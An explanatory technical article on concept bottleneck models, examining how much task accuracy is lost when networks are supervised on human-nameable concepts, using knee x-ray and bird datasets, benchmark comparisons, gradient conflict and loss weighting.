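# Training neural networks for accuracy and concept-based explanation together: when concept supervision costs little accuracy

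## What does it mean to train a network for accuracy and explanation at once?

A radiologist who grades osteoarthritis of the knee looks for signs in the x-ray such as bone spurs, hardened bone and a narrowed space between the bones of the joint. These signs determine the grade, which runs from 0 to 3 in the example used throughout this field. A neural network can learn to predict the grade straight from the pixels without representing any of the signs in a form a doctor would recognize. It can also learn the signs and the grade together, if radiologists have recorded both for the training x-rays. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this with ten radiological findings in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and much of the later literature builds on their setup. A doctor using such a network can check whether it detected a bone spur and what grade it would have predicted without one.

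A *concept* is a property of the input that people can name and check, such as "bone spur" or, in a photograph of a bird, "wing is red". A *concept label* records whether, or how strongly, the concept is present. The *task label* is the final answer, here the arthritis grade. The *prediction-only baseline* is the same network trained on task labels alone. Comparing against this baseline shows how much accuracy the network loses when concepts are added.

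The expectation that using concepts must reduce accuracy goes back to 2009. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) described animals by 85 semantic attributes and used a layer of attributes to recognize animals for which it had no training images. Other researchers built attribute-based classifiers for faces. Neural networks trained end to end, from pixels to label, soon became more accurate than both, and Koh and colleagues trace the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and concepts to that result. The result was weak evidence for a trade-off, because the networks differed from the attribute classifiers in the kind of model as well as in the absence of concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept-based models, still describes the trade-off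 as persistent.

### The training objective

A concept model has two parts. The concept part, g, turns an input x into k numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor, f, turns those numbers into the final label. Koh and colleagues give a simple recipe for converting an ordinary network: resize one of its layers to k units, then add a loss that pulls each unit toward its own concept label. For one training example with task label y and concept labels c₁ to cₖ, the loss is

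L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [ℓ₁(g₁(x), c₁) + … + ℓₖ(gₖ(x), cₖ)]

Here L is the task loss, which measures how far the predicted label is from the true one, and each ℓ does the same for a single concept. Training minimizes the total over all examples. The loss weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. The network needs concept labels only during training; afterward it predicts the concepts itself. Recent papers still use this weighted sum, for instance *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

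As λ approaches zero, the concept terms drop out and the network becomes the prediction-only baseline. It still has its k units, but none is trained to represent a bone spur. When λ is very large, the concept terms dominate, so the concept part fits the concept labels as closely as it can, even if this makes the grade predictions less accurate. The label predictor can use only the outputs of that fit.

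### Three orders of training

In independent training, the two parts of the network are trained separately and connected only when the network is used. The concept part learns to predict concepts from x-rays, and the label predictor learns to predict grades from the true concept labels that radiologists recorded. At test time, the label predictor instead receives predicted concepts, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. Knab and colleagues consider independent training the best suited to later corrections by a user, though it requires concept labels for both parts.

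Sequential training also starts by fitting the concept part to concept labels alone. The developer then freezes the concept part and trains the label predictor on its output, so the label predictor can adapt to the concept part's errors. For example, if the concept part detects bone spurs reliably and hardened bone poorly, the label predictor can give more weight to bone spurs. Sequential training corresponds to the limit of very large λ in the formula above.

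Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing the full weighted sum of the task and concept losses. The task loss now affects the concept part too, and can shift the concept values wherever that makes the predicted grade more accurate. This helps accuracy but also allows leakage, in which a unit named "bone spur" carries information about other things.

### Interventions and the three wirings

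An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the final label. Suppose the network predicts a bone spur, but the radiologist sees that the bright patch is an image artifact. The radiologist sets the bone spur value to zero, and the label predictor produces a new grade.

The procedure is less direct for bird species. In the sequential and joint versions, the label predictor takes raw scores, which have no fixed maximum, so a true value of 0 or 1 cannot replace them directly. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values on the training data. They also correct related concepts together, since a person who looks at a wing reports its color rather than answering a separate yes-or-no question for each possible color.

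An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't establish real-world causes. For example, correcting the model's value for swelling could improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling is correlated with arthritis but doesn't cause it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats interventions as a working test of whether a model uses its concepts or merely outputs them alongside the task label. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that bypasses its concepts should gain less when its predicted concept values are replaced with correct ones, and lose less when they are replaced with wrong ones. A network's result on this test depends first on how its parts connect. Three arrangements are easy to confuse because all of them train on both concept labels and task labels.

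A **multitask model** feeds one set of shared features into two separate outputs, one for the concepts and one for the label. The concept loss shapes the shared features during training, but no path leads from the concept outputs to the label, so changing a concept doesn't change the prediction. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, raise this as a weakness of multitask methods. Koh and colleagues trained such models for comparison but left them out of their intervention experiments for the same reason. Even if the concept outputs are correct, they are a second prediction about the x-ray and do not show how the network arrived at the grade.

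In a **full bottleneck**, the *concept bottleneck model* proper, the input determines the concepts, and the concepts alone determine the label. Changing a concept changes the prediction as much as the label predictor depends on that concept. If the label predictor is a single linear layer, its weights show this dependence directly. As Knab and colleagues spell out, the design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the label. If the concept set lacks completeness, meaning that it leaves out some of the input's information about the label, the network has to lose accuracy or let the missing information in through leakage.

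In a **partial bottleneck**, the network predicts the label from the supervised concepts and from further units that have no concept labels. The name comes from Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022), who predicted heart failure from British general practice records in *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*. A complete list of relevant concepts is hard to draw up for such records, and many entries are missing, so they let the network learn additional yes-or-no features of its own. They describe the resulting accuracy as comparable to that of prediction-only models. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, reduce the idea to a linear network with hidden layer Bx and output ABx. A full bottleneck trains all of Bx to match the concept labels, while a partial one splits B into two blocks, B₁ and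 B₂, and trains only B₂x to match them.

Changing a concept in a partial bottleneck may or may not change the prediction. The concepts feed into the prediction, but the free units form a *side channel*, a path to the label that avoids the supervised concepts. Koh and colleagues pointed out early on that a side channel may carry its own evidence about the concept the user is editing. For example, if a radiologist deletes the bone spur concept, the free units may still encode it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the label depends on the side channel alone and the concepts have no effect on it.

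Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the effect of correcting concepts depends on the number of free units and on training. They worked with bird photographs and only 22 concepts, too few to identify every species. With 20 free units, the model's accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. With 500, it hardly changed, although the larger model predicted the concepts about as well. This happened even though their design, unlike an ordinary partial bottleneck, also updates the free units when a correlated concept changes. After they added a loss term that penalizes wrong labels when all the concepts hold their true values, models of both sizes responded strongly to corrections. Anyone who relies on a partial bottleneck for explanations therefore needs to measure its response to interventions, which cannot be inferred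 from the architecture.

### The two standard data sets

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world data sets include concept labels. Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from two that do, and they differ in ways that affect how to interpret it.

The knee x-rays come from OAI, a dataset named after the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Koh and colleagues' version has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each representing one knee at one visit. The original severity scale has five levels. For most patients without clear arthritis, nobody had recorded the individual findings, so the concepts could not separate the two lowest levels, and the researchers merged them to get grades 0 to 3. They also dropped eight of the eighteen findings because those were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten are bone spurs at four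 sites, hardened bone at four sites, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint. All ten are ordinal, meaning they record a degree of severity. Each x-ray has its own concept labels, called instance-level labels, so two knees with the same grade can show different findings. OAI is a favorable case for concept models because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, all marked by a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the winning labels, and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Most later studies use these class-level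 labels.

Class-level labels give every image of a species the same concepts, so a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch is still labeled with a leg color. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the processed labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network that recognizes the species could also match every concept label by using what is typical of that species, without detecting any of the attributes in the image. Learning the species and learning the concepts are then nearly the same problem, so accuracy and explanation are probably easier to reconcile on CUB than they would be with labels for each photograph.

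### The accuracy gap and how to measure it fairly

The *accuracy gap* is the task accuracy of the prediction-only baseline minus that of the concept-supervised model, in percentage points. If the baseline identifies 82% of the birds correctly and the concept model 80%, the gap is 2 points. A negative gap means the concept model did better. On OAI, Koh and colleagues treat the grade as a number and report the typical size of the error in grades, so the model with the lower error is better there.

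The gap measures the accuracy lost to concept supervision only if the two models differ in nothing else. The choice of backbone, the pretrained image network on which both models are built, is enough to distort it. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the same concept model reaches 70.8% accuracy on CUB with an Inception backbone and 68.3% with the smaller ResNet18, a difference of 2.5 points with the concepts unchanged.

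Accuracy differs even more between whole experimental setups. The prediction-only baseline of Koh and colleagues classifies 82.5% of the CUB test images correctly, and that of Marcou and colleagues 68.6%. Comparing a bottleneck model from Marcou and colleagues with the baseline from Koh and colleagues would suggest an accuracy loss of about 13 points, even though the model shows no loss against the baseline in its own paper.

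The two models also need the same images, the same split into training and test sets, and the same amount of tuning. Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings for each CUB model on held-out validation data. Concept models have one more setting, λ. Choosing λ by task accuracy alone could make it so small that the concept model was effectively the baseline, so they picked the λ with the best task accuracy among models that also predicted the concepts well.

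The network's shape could still confound the comparison, because passing everything through 10 or 112 units might reduce accuracy even if the units had no assigned meaning. Koh and colleagues therefore gave their main baseline the same narrow layer as the concept models and left out only the concept loss. They also trained a baseline without the narrow layer, and it performed about as well on both data sets, so the narrow layer had not reduced the main baseline's accuracy.

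## How much accuracy is lost when the same network is trained with and without concepts?

On knee x-rays, a network that learns radiological findings along with the arthritis grade predicts the grade at least as well as one that learns the grade alone. On bird photographs, accuracy is 2.4 percentage points lower with concepts under joint training and 6.5 points lower under independent training. Koh and colleagues made these comparisons using the same network and the same tuning for the concept models and the baseline. In a 2026 benchmark table, the gap on the same bird photographs is 16 to 28 points, but the concept models there probably differ from the baseline in other ways besides the concepts.

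### The original comparison

For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They continued training its last 12 convolutional layers on 21,340 x-rays. An added layer predicts the ten findings from the network's features, and a small three-layer network predicts the grade from the findings. They chose settings on 3,709 other x-rays and tested on 11,320, with no patient in more than one of the three groups.

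For the birds they used Inception-v3, also pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the whole network on CUB. Here the label predictor is a single linear layer that turns 112 attribute scores into scores for 200 species. They set aside a fifth of the official training images to choose settings, then retrained each model on the full training set. Using the validation data, they chose a loss weight λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

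The table gives errors on test data. The OAI column shows the root mean square error in grades, which counts large mistakes more heavily. The CUB column shows the percentage of photographs that the model assigned to the wrong species. The ± figures are two standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | OAI error (grades) | CUB error (%) | CUB accuracy gap (points) |
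|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Prediction-only baseline | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 | 0 |
| Baseline without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 | −1.3 |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models have an error 0.023 grades lower than the baseline's, a reduction of about 5%. This difference is larger than the variation between runs, though it would hardly matter to a patient. The independent model's error is 0.006 grades lower than the baseline's, but this is less than the variation between its own runs, so the two are best treated as equally accurate.

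On CUB, the bird dataset, the joint model's gap of 2.4 points means about 140 more mistakes on the 5,794 test photographs, roughly one-seventh more than the baseline makes. The independent and sequential models each make over a third more mistakes than the baseline. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to the baseline and report no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, although a figure caption acknowledges "some trade-off" on CUB. The caption describes the results more accurately, since even the smallest of the three gaps is well outside the variation between runs.

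The multitask model learns the concepts but does not have to predict species through them. Its error rate on CUB is 1.3 points lower than the baseline's, so the concept labels helped the network learn better features for identifying species. The joint bottleneck's error rate is 3.7 points higher than the multitask model's, so accuracy on CUB fell only when the network had to predict species from the concepts alone. The 3.7 points only approximate the effect of this restriction, because the researchers tuned the weight of the concept loss separately for each model and attached the loss to a different layer in each.

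On the x-rays, the same restriction did not measurably increase error. The joint bottleneck's error is 0.418 and the multitask model's is 0.425, a difference within the variation between runs. A developer who wanted only accuracy would pick the multitask model for the birds, but for the x-rays the bottleneck is as accurate and also lets a doctor correct the findings.

### Why the birds cost accuracy and the x-rays did not

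Radiologists use the ten findings to assign the arthritis grade, so a network that predicts the findings correctly has most of the information needed to predict the grade. The bottleneck makes the network follow roughly the same steps as the radiologists.

Bird attributes are less closely tied to species. CUB's compilers chose them to describe what birds look like, and two similar species may differ in a detail that no attribute covers. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph, the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. Class-level labels hide this problem because they give each species a unique combination of attributes, so a network that predicted all 112 attributes correctly could identify every species.

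In practice, however, the sequential model in the original experiment gets 3.4% of the attributes wrong, about four per photograph, and its label predictor has no other input. The baseline can use any image feature that separates two species, even if it is not a named attribute. Joint training recovers much of the difference in accuracy because the task loss can adjust the attribute scores.

The type of label also affects the size of the gap. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck on a ResNet-18 with the same 112 attributes labeled in two ways. Accuracy was 72.6% with class-level labels but 58.2% with instance-level labels, which are assigned to each photograph separately. A prediction-only network is not trained on concept labels, so its accuracy would stay the same and the gap would widen by 14.4 points. The 2.4-point gap in the original experiment is therefore probably smaller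 than the gap for a data set with instance-level labels.

The preparation of the x-ray data may also have favored the concept models. Most patients without clear arthritis had no recorded findings apart from joint space narrowing. Koh and colleagues set the missing findings to zero, following an earlier study of the same data. This is medically plausible, but the grade therefore partly determined the concept labels. Merging the two lowest grades also removed a distinction that the baseline might have learned.

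The choice of findings also helped. The bottleneck models predicted the grade less accurately when the eight rare findings were included, which was one reason the researchers dropped them. A hospital that needed the full grading scale or a fixed list of findings might lose some accuracy, even though the models in this experiment did not.

### What the network gains from concept labels

A network trained only on grades might learn to detect bone spurs anyway, which would make concept labels unnecessary. Koh and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which learn to predict a concept from a weighted sum of a trained network's internal activations. They trained probes on several layers of the x-ray baseline and kept the most accurate.

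| Source of the concept prediction | OAI concept error | CUB concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Linear probe on the baseline | 0.680 | 9.3 |

Each x-ray finding was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. The probe accounts for roughly half of the variation in the findings, and the bottleneck models account for about 70%. On the birds, the probe makes nearly three times as many errors as the bottleneck. Its F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false alarms, is 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck.

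The researchers also probed a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn interpretable features without concept labels. Its concept error on the x-rays was 0.676, about the same as the ordinary baseline's. These results show that a user could not recover the concepts from the baselines as reliably as from a network trained on them. They don't prove that the baselines lack the concepts, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

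Concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed. Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random subsets of the data, and the sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays (roughly 5,300 instead of 21,340) performed as well as the baseline trained on all of them. However, each of the 5,300 images needs labels for ten findings and a grade, so the total number of labels rises from about 21,000 to 59,000. This trade makes sense where new patients are harder to find than a radiologist's time, and they recommend it when the doctor has to look at the image anyway.

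This effect was weaker on CUB, the bird data set. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the baseline when training images were scarce, but the baseline became more accurate as the number of images grew. Even the full data set has only about 30 training images per species. The accuracy gap therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the concepts, and a gap measured at one data set size may not hold at another.

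The largest advantage for concept models came from an artificial test. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species had its own type of scene, so every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path. At test time they shuffled the scenes, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop. A network that had learned to identify cuckoos by the forest path would give the wrong answer.

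The baseline misclassified 62.7% of the birds in this test, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. The bottlenecks were therefore 14.5 points more accurate, the reverse of the result on ordinary photographs. The researchers attribute this to many species sharing each attribute. Black wings appear against many backgrounds during training, so the background predicts wing color poorly even though it predicts species perfectly.

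All the models did badly on this test, and the concept errors were about twice as high as on ordinary CUB. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect. The effect would not appear, for instance, if the concepts were as closely tied to the background as the species were. The test still matters for interpreting the 2.4 points, because some of the accuracy that a prediction-only network gains on a standard test set may come from cues that stop working elsewhere.

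### A replication without a baseline

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, retrained the joint and sequential models before studying attacks on concept predictions. They used the published architectures for OAI and CUB and averaged over three random seeds. Their task errors were close to the original ones or slightly lower, but their concept errors on CUB did not match the originals.

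| Model and study | OAI task error | OAI concept error | CUB task error (%) | CUB concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, Koh and colleagues | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Joint, Sinha and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.58 | 19 | 13 |
| Sequential, Koh and colleagues | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Sequential, Sinha and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.56 | 24 | 7 |

The joint model in the replication gets four times as many bird attributes wrong as the original. Its concept error is even higher than that of the linear probe on the original baseline, which was never trained on concepts. Part of the reason may be that Sinha and colleagues set the concept weight to 0.001 on CUB, a tenth of the original value. The weight can't explain all of it, because the sequential model's concept error also doubled, and sequential training doesn't use the weight. A joint model can evidently reach 81% accuracy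 on the birds with much less accurate concept predictions than the original paper reported.

The third data set, ConceptMNIST, adds little evidence. It consists of handwritten digits labelled with twelve concepts. Ten of these identify the digit, and the other two record whether it has curved or straight lines. The models had task errors of 1% to 2%, as expected when the concepts include the answer.

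Sinha and colleagues did not train a prediction-only network on any of the three data sets, so their results confirm the concept models' task errors but not the accuracy gap. Comparing their joint error of 0.38 on the x-rays with the original baseline's 0.441 would mix two training setups.

Reported accuracies also vary between setups in recent papers. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 69.9% accuracy on CUB for a sequential bottleneck and 70.4% for an independent one, about six points below the original figures for models of the same name. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.5% for a joint model that passes probabilities to the label predictor and 67.3% for one that passes yes-or-no values. Its own method reaches 72.4%, clearly better than the older concept models. However, the results table doesn't include a prediction-only network, so readers can't tell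 how large the accuracy gap was or how much of it the new method closes.

### The gaps in a 2026 benchmark

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares a prediction-only network, which it calls a black box, with seven concept models. Besides CUB, it uses AwA2, which covers 50 animal species and 45 visible attributes in 37,322 images, and aPY, which has 32 varied classes of objects.

In the table, "hard" models pass yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, and "soft" models pass continuous scores. ProbCBM predicts a probability distribution for each concept to express uncertainty. IntCEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number and is trained to prepare for interventions. AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, so earlier predictions can inform later ones. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the gap to the black box in parentheses.

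| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0 (26.9) | 85.3 (4.0) | not reported |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 (27.5) | 83.6 (5.7) | not reported |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 (21.1) | 87.6 (1.7) | 79.7 (6.9) |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 (28.0) | 85.2 (4.1) | 79.2 (7.4) |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 (20.1) | 88.0 (1.3) | 86.3 (0.3) |
| IntCEM | 75.9 (16.0) | 88.4 (0.9) | 86.9 (−0.3) |
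| AR-CBM | 76.1 (15.8) | 88.4 (0.9) | 87.3 (−0.7) |

On AwA2 and aPY, the best concept models come within a point of the black box's accuracy or exceed it. On CUB, the best concept model is almost 16 points behind. All seven CUB models predict 95% to 96% of the attributes correctly, but their species accuracy ranges from 63.9% to 76.1%, so concept accuracy does not explain the spread.

The CUB gaps are hard to interpret because the models use different networks and training schedules. The hard and soft models use Inception and train for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. ProbCBM uses ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, IntCEM uses the larger ResNet-34 for 300, and AR-CBM uses Inception for 200. The paper describes the black box as a concept model that learns only the class labels, but omits it from the list of networks and training schedules. The black box's accuracy is 91.9%, 9.4 points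 above the baseline of Koh and colleagues, which suggests a stronger network or a better training procedure.

Longer training alone closes a good part of the gap. Training the soft joint model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy on CUB from 70.8% to 79.5% and barely changed its concept accuracy. That reduced the gap to the black box from 21.1 to 12.4 points. The longer-trained model would be 3 points behind the original baseline, which also used an Inception network and reached 82.5%. This comparison uses results from two papers, so it has the weakness described above, but the 3-point gap is much closer to the original 2.4 points than to 21.

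AwA2 and aPY allow a fairer comparison. For both data sets, the researchers trained small networks on features that a ResNet-18 had already computed for every image. The black box probably used the same features, in which case a better backbone cannot explain its lead over the soft joint model, which is 1.7 points on AwA2 and 6.9 on aPY. These gaps would then be more informative than any of the CUB figures in the table.

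The best-matched comparison in the paper is between each concept model and a version trained with an extra loss term, using the same backbone, data and training schedule. The term penalizes the concepts for carrying more information about the image than the task needs. One form of it raises the soft joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB. Another raises it from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, which removes nearly all of the 6.9-point gap to the black box. The concept labels did not change, so most of that gap came from how the model learned from them.

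### Matched baselines without human concept labels

Many recent concept models need no human annotation because they take their concepts from a vision-language model, which scores how well an image fits a piece of text. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares such bottlenecks with a linear classifier on the same frozen image encoder. Sharing the encoder avoids the main weakness of the CUB benchmark, but the paper still reports a systematic drop in accuracy. Training the bottleneck to imitate the linear classifier's outputs as well as to predict the correct labels reduces the drop.

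*AnyBottle* (2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy with a method that selects its own compact set of concepts. Its bottleneck matches a black-box teacher on most of six data sets, comes within two points on Dogs-10 and ISIC-7, and is more accurate on Flowers-102. The method can choose concepts that suit the task, so the result contrasts with the x-ray and bird experiments rather than replicating them. A radiologist who needs the network to use ten particular findings can't let the method choose the concepts.

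A small gap is also easy to get if the concepts do not constrain the network. In several popular designs, one linear layer turns image features into concept scores and another turns the scores into labels. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary classifier regardless of what the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, and it still classified more than 85% of the images correctly on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

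## How do the loss weight and the order of training change the trade?

Lowering the loss weight λ usually makes a jointly trained model better at the task and worse at the concepts. The lowest usable λ depends on the data. With λ = 0.01, the joint model of Koh and colleagues came within 2.4 points of the baseline on birds. With the same λ on x-rays, replacing the model's predicted findings with the correct ones made its grades slightly less accurate. The order of training also matters because it determines whether the task loss can change the concept values at all.

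### Two losses acting on the same layers

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, moving them opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that would raise the loss fastest. In a joint bottleneck, the label predictor receives only the task gradient, because the concept loss doesn't depend on the predictor's parameters. The layers that compute the concepts receive both gradients, which may point in different directions.

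Suppose these layers had only two parameters. For one batch of x-rays, the task gradient is (1, 0) and the concept gradient is (−0.5, 1). Joint training multiplies the concept gradient by λ and adds it to the task gradient, which gives (1 − 0.5λ, λ). For a small step, each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with this combined gradient. The task loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.5λ and the concept loss at 1.25λ − 0.5.

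| λ | Combined gradient | Speed at which task loss falls | Speed at which concept loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 | 3.25 |

A negative speed means the loss rises. The task loss falls at half its original speed at λ = 1, stops falling at λ = 2, and rises when λ is greater than 2. Both losses fall only when λ is between 0.4 and 2.

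If the concept gradient were (0.5, 1) instead, the task loss would fall at a speed of 1 + 0.5λ, so a larger λ would make it fall faster. This may be why the multitask model beat the baseline on CUB.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees (a negative dot product). They argue that conflict is not harmful by itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They hypothesize that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, because a step of ordinary size then improves the loss with the larger gradient less than predicted and worsens the other loss more than predicted.

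### Removing the conflicting part

One remedy is to subtract the part of the concept gradient that points against the task gradient. If t is the task gradient and c the concept gradient, and their dot product is negative, the corrected concept gradient is

c − (c·t / |t|²) t

In the example, c·t is −0.5 and |t|² is 1, so the corrected gradient is (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The combined gradient becomes (1, λ), and the task loss falls at its full speed of 1 for any λ. But the concept loss falls more slowly. At λ = 1, its speed is 0.5, compared with 0.75 without the correction, and below λ = 0.5 the concept loss rises.

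PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, corrects both gradients in the same way. The task gradient becomes (0.8, 0.4), and the combined gradient at λ = 1 is (0.8, 1.4). The task loss falls at a rate of 0.8 and the concept loss at a rate of 1. Both losses fall faster than with the plain sum, partly because the step is 44% longer.

Neither version helps when the task and concept gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stalls, although Yu and colleagues expect the randomness of small batches to make this rare. Correcting only the concept gradient leaves the task gradient in place, so training continues as if there were no concept labels. With exact gradients and small steps, this one-sided rule can converge only where the task gradient is zero. It suits a developer who wants better concepts only if task accuracy does not fall.

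PCGrad's guarantees also cover only two losses. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that with three or more, PCGrad's averaged step can still raise one of them. This would matter to a developer who treated each of the 112 bird attributes as a separate objective instead of adding their losses into one concept loss.

### The Pareto front

A model is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available model is at least as good on both losses and better on one. The *Pareto front* is the set of loss pairs that these models reach. If one model minimizes both losses, the front is a single point and learning the concepts doesn't raise the task loss. Otherwise, moving along the front lowers one loss and raises the other.

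Joint training settles where the task gradient plus λ times the concept gradient is zero. At that point, either both gradients are zero, or they point in opposite directions and no small change to the parameters can reduce both losses. Conflict between the gradients early in training may disappear later, so the trade-off is the conflict that remains at the end.

Removing gradient conflicts during training therefore can't remove a real trade-off. With two losses, PCGrad can stop anywhere that training on their plain sum can, and at other points too, according to *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). In the experiments of *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), PCGrad's final balance between two losses depended on the network's starting parameters. A developer who wants a particular balance may find it easier to adjust the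 loss weight λ.

But varying λ can miss part of the front. On a graph with one loss on each axis, all models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimizing the sum moves that line toward the origin until it touches the last achievable point. If the front bulges toward the origin, each point on it minimizes the sum for some value of λ. If the front has a dent, the line stops at the edges of the dent, and no value of λ reaches the models inside.

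Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained several bottlenecks on features from the same image network, which reached 74.9% accuracy on CUB without concepts. The table shows the four whose predictions depend on the concepts alone. The stochastic model learns correlations between concepts, the autoregressive one predicts concepts one after another, and CREAM, their own design, follows a graph of permitted links between concepts and species.

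| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| CREAM | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| Stochastic | 70.6 | 90.3 |
| Autoregressive | 67.0 | 94.2 |

No model in the table beats another on both measures, so all four are Pareto-optimal within this group. Yet a weighted sum of the two accuracies would never select CREAM, because it beats the standard bottleneck only if a point of concept accuracy is worth more than 0.55 points of task accuracy, and it beats the stochastic model only if that point is worth less than 0.13. These models differ in design rather than in λ, but a weighted sum of losses can miss Pareto-optimal trade-offs during training for the same geometric reason.

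Tuning the loss weight λ on a dented front can be erratic. *Data vs. Physics* (2021) describes how, in networks that must fit both measurements and a physical equation, a small change in the weight can make training jump between a few distant solutions on the dented parts. If λ = 0.1 gives poor concepts and λ = 0.2 gives poor task accuracy, there may still be a good compromise that training would miss at every value in between.

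### Why λ values from different papers are not comparable

Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. As they write the formula, λ multiplies a sum over concepts, so the ten x-ray findings have a total weight of 10 and the 112 bird attributes have a total weight of 1.12. The total concept weight is therefore about nine times as large for the x-rays as for the birds, rather than a hundred times.

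Even the totals are only roughly comparable, because the losses have different scales. The x-ray model uses squared errors for both the grade and the findings. The bird model uses cross-entropy, which depends on the number of possible answers. A network that guesses evenly among 200 species has a task loss of about 5.3, while guessing evenly on a yes-or-no attribute gives a loss of about 0.69. At the start of training, the weighted concept loss on CUB would therefore be about 0.8, or 13% of the total. Koh and colleagues also gave more weight to cases where an attribute is present, since these are rarer, and then normalized the result, so the proportion in their code may differ.

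Other papers define the balance in other ways:

- *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) averages the concept loss over the available labels instead of adding it up. With 112 concepts, a weight of 1.12 on an average has the same effect as 0.01 on a sum.
- *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps rescaling the concept loss during training, using running averages, so that it stays proportional to the task loss. A weight of 1 then makes the two terms about equal throughout.
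- *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) restricts λ to values between 0 and 1 and uses it to divide emphasis between interpretability and task accuracy.

A developer who copies the loss weight λ from one of these papers into another's code could change the strength of concept supervision a hundredfold. The relative size of the two weighted losses during training is a better guide to that strength than λ alone.

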